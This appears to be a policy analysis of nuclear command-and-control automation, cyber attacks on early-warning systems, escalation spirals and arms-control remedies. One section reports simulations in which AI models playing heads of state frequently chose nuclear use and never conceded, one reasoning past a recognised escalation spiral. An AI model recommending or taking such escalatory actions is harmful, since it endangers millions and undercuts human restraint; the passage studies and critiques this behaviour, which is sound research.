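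Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in Britain. Respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

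| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

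In the first study, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. The second study dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. This made the two versions more alike, which may be why the effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

The politicians were more willing to back down in the face of an automated threat, even though they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Politicians might also find it easier to explain to voters why they gave in to an unprecedented machine. The study's design may also have magnified the difference, because each politician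 read both versions and could compare them in a way that a real government would not.

The effects are modest, and the experiment removed the largest obstacle to making such a threat work. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Real governments would have trouble proving this because automation depends on software that outsiders can't see. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to pulling out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add that states would be unlikely to share the program's code and might bluff to get the advantage without the danger.

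A state's claim to have an automatic launch system could make its nuclear threats more credible even if its adversary doubts the claim. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B's leader would carry out a nuclear threat, but that an automatic system would certainly do so. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has such a system, A's estimate of the probability of a launch rises from 0.1 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

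The hypothetical Russian system's dependence on early-warning data was also a weakness, and one that matters for countering algorithms. An attacker who corrupted the data could either prevent the launch or cause it.

### The case for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists want the United States to build a dead-hand system. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI are shortening the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They fear that the existing command system may be too slow. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. Their 2024 article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, proposes something closer to predelegation, with a machine in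 place of the commander: the president would choose responses beforehand, and the system would match them to the attack it detected.

Singer (2026), a critic of nuclear automation, lends their premise some support in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. He explains that hypersonic gliders are not much faster than long-range ballistic missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. He estimates that this could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

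O'Brien (2019) replied to the proposal within a month in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Another contributor to War on the Rocks thought it a mistake to dismiss the subject as a Hollywood delusion, because the United States and Russia had long used automation in their warning systems.

Schwartz and Horowitz point to the shortage of real attack data for training a model, and to failures of automation in less demanding settings. A flight-control program contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The stock market recovered, but a nuclear launch could not be undone.

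Shorter warning is a good reason to protect the chain of command, but a much weaker one for letting a machine respond, because American submarines at sea don't need an order within ten minutes. A surviving successor or a commander with delegated authority could order them to retaliate later.

The risk of responding to a false warning also depends on what triggers the system. Lowther and McGiffin worry about the minutes after either a launch detection or a nuclear detonation. A system that acted on a launch detection would lack Perimeter's main protection against false warnings, which was that it waited for detonations.

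### Which states are most likely to automate

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued with colleagues in 2019 that a state's willingness to automate launch depends on how secure it feels. A government that trusts its second strike gains little from automation and has no reason to risk an accident, but one that expects to lose its weapons or its command may think the risk worth taking. Horowitz developed the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026). He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers fits this pattern because Moscow sees its conventional forces as inferior to America's. The United States, by contrast, decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber.

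This argument would predict North Korea's 2022 law, which requires an automatic nuclear strike if the country's command system is in danger. The American and British cases fit it less well. Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in 1957, when the United States had far more of them than the Soviet Union. British prime ministers write letters of last resort even though the country's submarines are very hard to find. Each government had reason to trust its weapons more than its ability to order their use. A could therefore push B towards delegation by attacking B's communications, without threatening its missiles.

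Fear also affects which mistakes a state tries hardest to avoid. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worried mainly about false warnings of an attack, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real one, because they doubted their early-warning systems and feared a sudden American strike. A government with that priority has more reason to adopt software that reacts quickly, even if it raises more false alarms. China's larger arsenal and new warning satellites may have eased this fear since 2019.

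The type of government may also matter. A dictator who fears a coup has reason to distrust officers with launch authority, and might prefer a machine that a few loyalists control. Horowitz accepts that such rulers may at first resist automation because they want to keep power themselves, but he thinks distrust of their soldiers could gradually overcome that reluctance.

He also expects the danger to change as the technology matures. People tend to overestimate a new technology at first, which is when states are most likely to use it for tasks it can't yet perform reliably. After some failures, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. The riskiest time would be when AI is impressive enough for a frightened government to adopt but still fails under conditions nobody has tested.

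With only nine nuclear-armed states, no statistical test can settle whether insecurity causes states to delegate or automate launch. Still, insecurity explains the known cases better than technical ability does. The United States could have built a dead hand at least as easily as the Soviet Union, but it chose to rely on people.

### Would any leader give up the decision?

Singer thinks the debate overestimates the danger of machines launching nuclear weapons. He argues that politicians are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power, and China's system reserves the launch decision for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals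 from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than the number makes it look, because a government would probably not advertise for a secret launch system. The political argument is stronger and makes a fully automatic system in peacetime seem very unlikely. Horowitz likewise lists leaders' wish to keep control as one reason the risks may be exaggerated.

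But the argument works best for a leader who expects to be alive and in contact with the armed forces. By the time a dead hand acts, that leader has no personal control left to protect. Setting one up may even seem to extend the leader's power, because the leader's wishes can still be carried out after death. Eisenhower cared deeply about civilian control and accepted delegation reluctantly. He seems to have concluded that instructions he wrote himself were better than leaving his generals with none.

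Leaders can also keep the final decision and automate the judgement that leads to it. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that compared American and Soviet strength during the Cold War. Soviet leaders kept the power to launch but relied on the program, which was meant to show when a pre-emptive nuclear strike had become necessary to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched what their leaders already believed, so the program's results reinforced the fear of an American attack. Many of those leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them readier to trust a numerical answer.

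## How the steps combine into an escalation spiral, and what can stop it

One exchange of precautions can end without further escalation. State A might jam a satellite link, State B might put its forces on alert, and both might stand down a week later. The steps form a spiral only if B's precautions give A a reason to attack again and the new attack frightens B further.

### The loop between A and B

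| Step | What strengthens it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A disrupts B's network | B's missiles keep hitting A's ships, and one hub guides them all | A can protect its ships another way, or knows which sites to avoid |
| 2. B fears losing warning or command | Shared hubs, few backups, knowledge of an enemy plan to blind it | Another sensor that still works, or a known innocent cause |
| 3. B raises its alert or delegates launch | Vulnerable missiles, leaders who may soon be out of contact | Submarines that can retaliate days later |
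| 4. A sees the preparations and fears a launch | Alert measures that look the same whether B means to defend or attack | Measures that protect weapons without readying them to fire, and leaders who can still talk |
| 5. A has more reason to disrupt | Hope of preventing the launch, and access to B's networks that B may soon discover | Doubt that an attack would stop every missile |

A can see some of B's preparations much better than others. Satellites can detect mobile launchers leaving their bases and submarines putting to sea, but B may delegate authority with only a message to a few officers. If A never learns of the delegation, it has no new reason to attack, but also none to spare B's communications.

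B's alert could also persuade A to hold back. Suppose B is ready to fire 100 warheads and A expects an attack on B's command posts to stop 90 of them. Ten would still arrive, and B might not have fired at all if A hadn't attacked. A would have little reason to attack unless it was already convinced that B was going to launch.

How far the loop escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose B answers every unit of disruption with 0.9 units of alert measures, and A answers every unit of alert measures with 0.8 units of new disruption. Each round of disruption is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the size of the last, and the total levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 times the original attack. If A answers with 1.2 units instead, each round is 1.08 times the size of the last, and the total grows without limit. Nobody can measure alarm in such units, but the example illustrates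 why two frightened states don't necessarily escalate without limit, and why restraint by one of them may be enough to prevent it.

Delegation doesn't fit this picture of smooth escalation, because B either gives a commander launch authority or doesn't. Cancelling that authority requires the communications that A is attacking. If a dead hand is already switched on, one round of escalation could be enough to trigger it.

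### A secret that makes its owner bold

In the steps so far, B has known that something was wrong. But A may also have hacked B's nuclear command months before the crisis without B noticing. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that a hidden intrusion is more insidious than a visible one.

A state can deter an enemy by displaying its nuclear weapons, because an enemy who knows how many missiles the state has still can't stop them all. But an exploit loses its value when the enemy learns about it. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. *Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay, 2020) reports that the Soviets changed their communications protocols after a spy exposed the American programme to disrupt their nuclear command.

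A would like B to know that B's missiles may not fire, because B would then be more careful. But B can't credibly promise to leave the vulnerability unfixed once it knows, so A keeps it secret. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A grows more confident, while B keeps relying on a deterrent that may no longer work. An ally of B might also provoke A because it trusts B to protect it.

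The game of chicken shows how this can end badly. Each side either stands firm or submits. Let w be the value of winning, c of a compromise in which both submit, s of submitting to a rival who stands firm, and d of the disaster if both stand firm, with w > c > s > d. If the rival stands firm with probability q, standing firm is worth (1 − q)w + qd on average, and submitting is worth (1 − q)c + qs. Standing firm pays when

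q < (w − c)/(w − c + s − d)

With values of 10, 5, 0 and −95, the limit is 5/100, or 5 per cent, so A should submit unless B is almost certain to submit. Suppose A thinks its exploit would stop most of B's missiles, which changes the value of disaster from −95 to −5. The limit then rises to 5/10, or 50 per cent.

If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will stand firm, the exploit changes A's best choice from submitting to standing firm. Submitting is worth 4 to A with or without the exploit. Standing firm is worth −11 without it (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 95) and 7 with it (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5).

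B doesn't know any of this, so it thinks A should back down and may stand firm itself. A's estimate of −5 could also be wrong, because B may have replaced the software last month or kept an old radio that A never found. Both sides would then stand firm and suffer the full disaster.

Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possible outcomes of a nuclear crisis by whether an intrusion is real and what the target notices.

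| What B detects | If there is no intrusion | If there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | Higher risk of war, because B overrates its position |
| An intrusion it can't repair | A can bluff, or B may launch early for fear of losing its weapons | A can coerce B, or B may launch early for fear of losing its weapons |
| An intrusion it thinks it has repaired | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

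Repair restores the military balance, but B now believes, rightly or wrongly, that A was preparing to disarm it, so even a false alarm can start a spiral.

Dead-hand escalation belongs mostly in the middle row, where B knows that it is losing control and can't fix the problem in time. Gartzke and Lindsay think B might also compromise, because it has learned that a war would go worse than it expected. In the International Crisis Wargame, some vulnerable teams showed more restraint, while others delegated or automated launch.

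Once A reveals an exploit, it has leverage only until B repairs the damage, after which B can go back on any concession it made. Because its access is short-lived, A is also under pressure to attack while it can. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state can break in and the weak one is unlikely to notice.

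### What a formal model adds

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper, 2017), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, presents the same argument as a model. Each side's exploit has a probability, p, of stopping the other's nuclear attack. With the payoffs used above, Soper's formula raises the limit from 5 per cent to 5 per cent ÷ (1 − p).

| Chance that A's exploit works | A stands firm if B's chance of standing firm is below |
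|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| Above 95% | Any value |

An exploit makes A much bolder only if it is very reliable, and one that works half the time hardly changes A's decision. Soper expects this to be true of most nuclear confrontations, because disaster is so much worse than submission.

The model has three main results, which depend on whether each side's exploit passes the 95 per cent threshold.

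If neither passes it, the game is still chicken. One side may yield, but in another equilibrium both choose partly at random, and the exploits do not change the probability of a full nuclear exchange. Without exploits, each side stands firm 5 per cent of the time, so both stand firm, and a full exchange follows, in 0.25 per cent of crises. With exploits that work 80 per cent of the time, each side stands firm 25 per cent of the time. Both then stand firm in 6.25 per cent of crises, and both exploits fail in 4 per cent of those, so a full exchange still follows in 0.25 per cent of crises.

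If only one side passes the threshold, it stands firm and the other submits. If both pass it, both always stand firm, but an exchange becomes less likely because the exploits usually work. If each side's exploit works 97 per cent of the time, both fail only 0.09 per cent of the time.

These results understate the risk of a successful nuclear attack, because Soper's "general nuclear exchange" includes only cases in which both attacks succeed. In the model, two states that stand firm both launch, but one attack may succeed while the other fails. The chance that at least one nuclear attack succeeds rises from 0.25 per cent without exploits to 2.25 per cent when both exploits work 80 per cent of the time, and to almost 6 per cent when both work 97 per cent of the time.

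The basic model also assumes that each side knows how good the other's exploit is. The weaker side submits because it has this knowledge, which the commitment problem takes away. In an extension, the players know only how likely a rival is to have a strong exploit. If both think this is likely enough, players without one submit, so suspicion can partly replace knowledge. Gartzke and Lindsay expect nuclear states to become aware of the general risk but still underestimate how vulnerable they are.

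### Would machine speed outrun the leaders?

Each round of the loop takes time if leaders have to meet, argue and send orders. According to the "flash war" argument, automated systems could cut that time to seconds. B's air defences might fire at A's drones, A's software might respond by striking the radar that guided the air defences, and B's software might classify the loss of the radar as the start of a larger attack. By the time either government met, its forces would already be fighting over the sensors that warn of nuclear attack.

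Nazir and Imtiaz apply the argument to nuclear warning in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (2026). They write that designers are building military AI to shorten the interval between detection and decision, the same interval that gave Stanislav Petrov time to think in 1983.

The best-known game on the subject gives the argument some support. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had experts play out a future confrontation in East Asia in which the armed forces relied heavily on autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to show resolve, which reduced human control when it was most needed. One game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. In 2024, CSIS still considered claims about AI and instability largely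 untested.

People in other games and in real alarms have tried to gain time. The informed players in the CSIS game wanted to confuse Purple's software partly so that humans could step in. In 1961 General Power sent his bombers to their runways and waited. In Wong's game, however, a machine had already fired, which makes a crisis harder to slow.

Speed also matters much more at some points in the loop than at others. A drone can attack a radar within seconds of detecting it, but people still decide whether B raises its nuclear alert or delegates launch, and they can take hours unless they believe missiles are on the way. A flash war would therefore probably begin as a conventional war. The nuclear danger would come when leaders learned, all at once, that they had lost several sensors and nobody could yet explain why.

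### Simulations with AI models as leaders

If leaders ask AI models for advice in such a moment, the models' recommendations matter. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a simulation at King's College London in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played heads of state. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, each leading one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

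On every turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. They picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or exceeded the level of limited nuclear use. This may slightly overstate actual nuclear use, since two of the higher-ranked options were threats. The models never chose any of the eight options involving a concession. After one side made a nuclear move, the other reduced its level of escalation only a quarter of the time.

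GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne concedes that the timed games used different scenarios, so the wording of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear campaign and a final warning, but a rule simulating accidents turned both into all-out war. The rule randomly made 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear moves more severe, and the opponent was not told that the result was unintended.

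Recognising an escalation spiral did not reliably stop it. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that each side's defensive preparations could look like plans for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but then chose a large escalation, reasoning that backing down would encourage every rival.

The rules encouraged this. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and in another that backing down would cause allies to defect. A player that followed these instructions closely would have had little reason to concede anything.

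League and Dawson (2026), two Lawrence Livermore analysts, report a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one state received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

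This suggests that the goal caused the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. Payne attributes the behaviour largely to the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing for War on the Rocks, blame training texts in which arguments for escalation far outnumber arguments for restraint. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the type of moves separately, which would be an inexpensive way to find out how much of the 95 per cent comes from the rules.

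When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in Payne's simulation, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This counts against Nazir and Imtiaz's much broader conclusion that the simulation "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks also objects to reading such games as proof that AI will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation.

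Simulations can show how a model responds to a given set of instructions, and researchers can change one sentence and run the game again. This makes them useful for testing an AI adviser before a government relies on it. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation and risk. On that view, a model's tendency to rule out concessions could matter even if no machine ever controls a weapon.

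These simulated games are much weaker evidence about states. Unlike a national leader, a model has no family in the capital and no cabinet that can overrule it. Running a model a thousand times measures that model precisely, as League and Dawson point out, but repetition can't reveal a bias that every run shares. A model may also be reproducing history from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested, and may behave differently.

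Payne's simulation also left out the central problem of blinding, which is deciding what a dead radar means. Every turn, each player received figures for both sides' conventional and nuclear forces, so neither had to make that decision.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Cyber operations have seldom made crises more violent, and Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* gathers several explanations why. Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke point out that most hacking does little physical damage, and the damage seldom lasts. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan stress that exploits are hard to build and keep working, which makes hacking a clumsy tool for coercion. Schneider and Sarah Kreps concluded that cyberattacks may not provoke the same emotions as more open uses of force. Rivals may also hold back because their civilian and military systems depend on the same networks.

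Some of these explanations apply to the island war better than others. B's leaders may well react more calmly to a hacked data centre than to a bombed one where technicians died. But the damage being temporary would do little to reassure them if they feared a first strike during the outage. There is also no known case of one nuclear power disabling another's missile warning during a war between them.

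Even Gartzke and Lindsay, who set out the danger most clearly, describe the present risk of nuclear war as minuscule and expect attacks on nuclear command to raise it only slightly. They still worry because the consequences of a nuclear war would be so terrible.

A spiral also continues only if both governments keep choosing the more dangerous response, and leaders under threat have often declined to. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed that the United States would respond to such an attack by striking a missile site. Kennedy decided to wait, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day.

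In November 1983, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, saw the signs and advised against raising the American alert in response. His advice stopped the spiral at step 4. A later review for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the officers in charge had made the right decision, but had relied on instinct because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

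## Ways to limit the danger, and what each costs

Restraint depended on the judgment of a president in 1962 and a general in 1983. Governments could make it depend less on individual judgment by changing what State A attacks, how State B builds its network, or what the two agree on before a crisis. Most of these steps would make a conventional war harder to fight, which is the main reason governments have taken so few of them.

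### What the attacker can leave alone

A could keep B's nuclear warning and command systems off its target lists. American planners already keep a no-strike list of sites such as hospitals and embassies, and a restricted list of targets that need special approval. A could put B's warning radars and B's links to its nuclear forces on a no-strike list, and require A's head of government to approve any attack on a shared data centre.

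Holding back would put more of A's own forces at risk. Suppose that disabling the shared centre would save 2,000 sailors and that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. The attack would then kill more people on average than it saved if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 50,000 (2,000 ÷ 100,000,000). No intelligence staff can estimate a risk that precisely, and an admiral in the middle of a battle will be thinking about the sailors, which is a reason to settle the rule in peacetime. The calculation omits the possibility that holding back could also raise the nuclear risk, if A began to lose the war and its leaders considered using nuclear weapons themselves.

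A can also use milder means, such as jamming B's receivers around the island for two hours while a convoy passes instead of destroying the satellite that feeds them. The jammer has to stay in range and keep transmitting, which makes it easy to find, and the effect ends when it stops. B's officers can't know during an outage that it is reversible, but they can see that it is local. A first strike would require A to blind B in every direction, so if B's radars still work elsewhere, that is good evidence that A isn't launching one.

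If A spares B's warning systems, blackouts become rare, so one caused by a broken cable or a stray missile would alarm B much more than if blackouts were common. In the earlier illustrative figures, a blackout raised B's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack to 9 per cent when blackouts were common and to 71 per cent when they were rare. Sparing the systems still seems worthwhile, because B's sensors would show an empty sky nearly all the time, but A would need a quick way to explain a mistake.

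A could also tell B which systems it is sparing. The promise alone proves little, because a state planning a surprise attack would say the same thing. But B can check it without trusting A. If B's warning satellites keep working day after day while A jams almost everything else, B has evidence that A is keeping its promise.

B could abuse the centre's protection by moving its ship-hunting software there. The law of war deals with a similar abuse by withdrawing a hospital's protection if soldiers use it to attack the enemy. Applying that rule here would recreate A's original problem, because the centre would be a legitimate target and also the one A most needs to leave alone.

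India and Pakistan have a working version of such a list. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and similar sites, but not nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) asserts that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 conflict. Indian officers denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the dispute was over the kind of site the lists leave out.

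### Sparing someone who can end the war

American strategists argued for decades about whether to kill the Soviet leadership in a nuclear war. In the early 1960s, planners under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to preserve Soviet command centres, at least at first, so that Moscow could still stop fighting. President Jimmy Carter's Presidential Directive 59 of July 1980 gave more weight to attacking leaders and their means of control. Its supporters thought that Soviet leaders valued their own survival and power above all, so threatening these would deter them best. Colin Gray and Keith Payne went further in *Victory Is Possible* (1980) and proposed destroying Soviet political authority as a war aim.

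In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball doubted that either side could keep a nuclear war limited, partly because command systems were so vulnerable. If one side destroyed the other's command system, there might be nobody left to agree to a ceasefire and make the surviving forces obey it. Planners could compromise by listing the leaders as targets but letting the president withhold the strikes. That kept both the threat and the chance to negotiate, but Soviet leaders could see only the threat, and their fear of decapitation was one reason for Perimeter.

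The same argument applies to attacks on algorithms. To end the island war, B's leaders must understand what is happening, believe an offer from A and reach their own commanders. The informed players in the CSIS game wanted to spoof the software that helps a rival's leaders analyse a crisis. Such an attack might lead B's leaders to dismiss a genuine ceasefire offer as another trick.

A could attack the planning tools of B's fleet and leave those of B's head of state alone. B's leaders would still direct the war competently, and they could use their communication links to order a nuclear strike. But cutting those links would protect A less than it seems to, because a state that expects to lose them will try to arrange for retaliation without them.

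### Knowing what to spare

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The embassy was supposed to be safe from attack, but American databases still listed it at its old address. Records of where an adversary's software runs could go out of date more easily, because software is much easier to move than an embassy.

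A map of B's network can greatly reduce the risk of hitting nuclear warning by mistake, but it doesn't remove it. In an invented example, B has 20 military data centres, four of which handle nuclear warning, and A wants to destroy five. If A picks at random, it has a 72 per cent chance of hitting at least one of the four. If A's intelligence service maps the network and classifies each centre correctly 80 per cent of the time, about 14 centres will look safe to attack, but roughly 6 per cent of those will actually handle warning. If A destroys five of the centres that look safe, it still has about a 26 per cent chance of hitting nuclear warning.

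Mapping B's systems is dangerous too. To learn whether missile alerts pass through a data centre, A may have to break into it, and B could mistake the spying for sabotage. CSIS saw a related problem in its own results, a possible new form of inadvertent escalation in which a state tries to reduce its uncertainty by testing its rival's capabilities.

Some ways of collecting intelligence are less threatening. The Danish investigation of Russia's Kosvinsky Kamen command post relied on procurement records, and satellites can photograph a data centre's power lines and cooling plant. These methods show where B is building and how large the site is, but rarely what software runs there. A could also presume that every large military data centre supports nuclear warning until it has evidence otherwise. That would be safe, but it would stop A from attacking many legitimate targets.

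B could tell A which sites matter. It has good reason to, but the list would help an enemy plan a first strike, and B would be tempted to add conventional sites to protect them. Discussion in general terms is easier. CSIS proposes unofficial dialogues and joint tabletop exercises so that American and Chinese officials discuss strike networks and automation before a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. These talks might establish which kinds of attack each side would find most alarming, though they would not produce a list of sites.

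### What the defender can change

B could run its nuclear warning and command on satellites, links and computers that its conventional forces don't use. The United States is doing part of this, for communications. Its protected satellites carry both nuclear and battlefield messages, and the Space Force plans to move the nuclear ones to a separate system. In July 2025 it gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for the new system's first satellites.

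States resist separating nuclear and conventional systems partly because of the cost and partly because conventional forces need the same data. The crew of a ship under missile attack wants the warning satellite's report as much as the president does, and a navy would object strongly to losing it. Sharing also spreads nuclear warning across more sensors, which makes it harder to destroy. Some governments may prefer to keep the systems mixed, because an enemy who fears hitting nuclear command by mistake may also leave conventional headquarters alone. A separate system also gives an enemy planning a first strike a clearer target, as Schneider's network analysis suggested.

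Separating only the processing would avoid some of these objections. B could keep its shared sensors but send their readings directly to a second computer centre that handles only missile warning. A could then disable the ship-hunting software without stopping the missile alerts. This costs far less than a second set of satellites. However, it does not help B if A attacks the sensors, and A has to know that the second centre exists.

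Backup sensors reduce the damage from any one attack. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities to make systems more resilient and reduce the incentive to attack them. It also lists AI systems becoming single points of failure as one of three main sources of risk, along with the role of humans and the balance between attack and defence. But backups that keep B's nuclear warning working may also help B keep finding A's ships, so A has mixed feelings about them, even though it would be safer if B were never blind.

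Survivable forces matter more than any sensor, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack has little reason to launch early. They are also the most expensive remedy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), the American programme to replace submarines, missiles and bombers will cost about $1 trillion over the next decade, and most of it is late and over budget. This spending reduces the pressure to launch early only if it buys forces that can survive an attack. New missiles in fixed silos could leave that pressure unchanged.

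The Arms Control Association suggests that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This requires little new equipment, but leaders would have to accept the risk of losing their silo-based missiles while they wait to be sure an attack is real.

A government can also examine its own system for weaknesses without a rival's consent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

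The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions on which earlier reviews may have relied, including that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately. A review concerned with blinding would have to look beyond ordinary faults. Reviewers could remove a third of the sensors from a warning model, feed it corrupted data and see whether operators notice. They could also trace every communications line to its switch, which nobody seems to have done properly before the four-minute blackout of 1961. Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' project made a similar suggestion, calling for more "red teams", which attack their own side's AI to find its weaknesses.

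Reviews are cheap compared with satellites and would be worth holding even if war never came. Their main weakness is that software changes after the review ends. The findings also have to stay largely secret, so B's review may make B safer without giving A any reason to believe that B is safer.

### Rules against interference

From 1972, American and Soviet arms treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means", the satellites and other remote sensors used to check compliance. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, kept this rule, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

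CFR says the rule also gave Washington and Moscow some confidence that neither was attacking the other's early-warning systems. It warns that analysts who see interference with a warning satellite could now suspect that an attack is under way. This probably overstates how much protection the two sides have lost. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the obligation as covering the means of "monitoring compliance", and the treaty did not list which satellites that included. There was a good case that the rule protected an infrared satellite that watches missile tests as well as missile attacks, but a weaker case that it protected a radar built only for warning. Few people would have expected the rule to survive the first days of a war between the parties, and China was never bound by it.

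Russia offered to keep observing New START's central limits informally, but the United States let the treaty expire without replying (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Washington wants a new agreement, and CFR's priorities for one include a renewed promise not to interfere with national technical means. The two governments could make that promise separately from a wider agreement, since it doesn't depend on agreed warhead numbers or inspections. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants any deal to include China, which has shown little interest in formal limits on its arsenal. A rule against interfering with satellites might be easier for Beijing to accept, now that it is building its own warning satellites.

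Two older agreements address blinding more directly. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement has no expiry date. In 1989 they agreed that their forces would not interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, but this agreement applies only in peacetime.

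Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in 2014 that the major powers agree not to hack into one another's nuclear command systems. This agreement would ban spying as well as sabotage, so intelligence agencies would lose a source of early information about a rival's nuclear plans.

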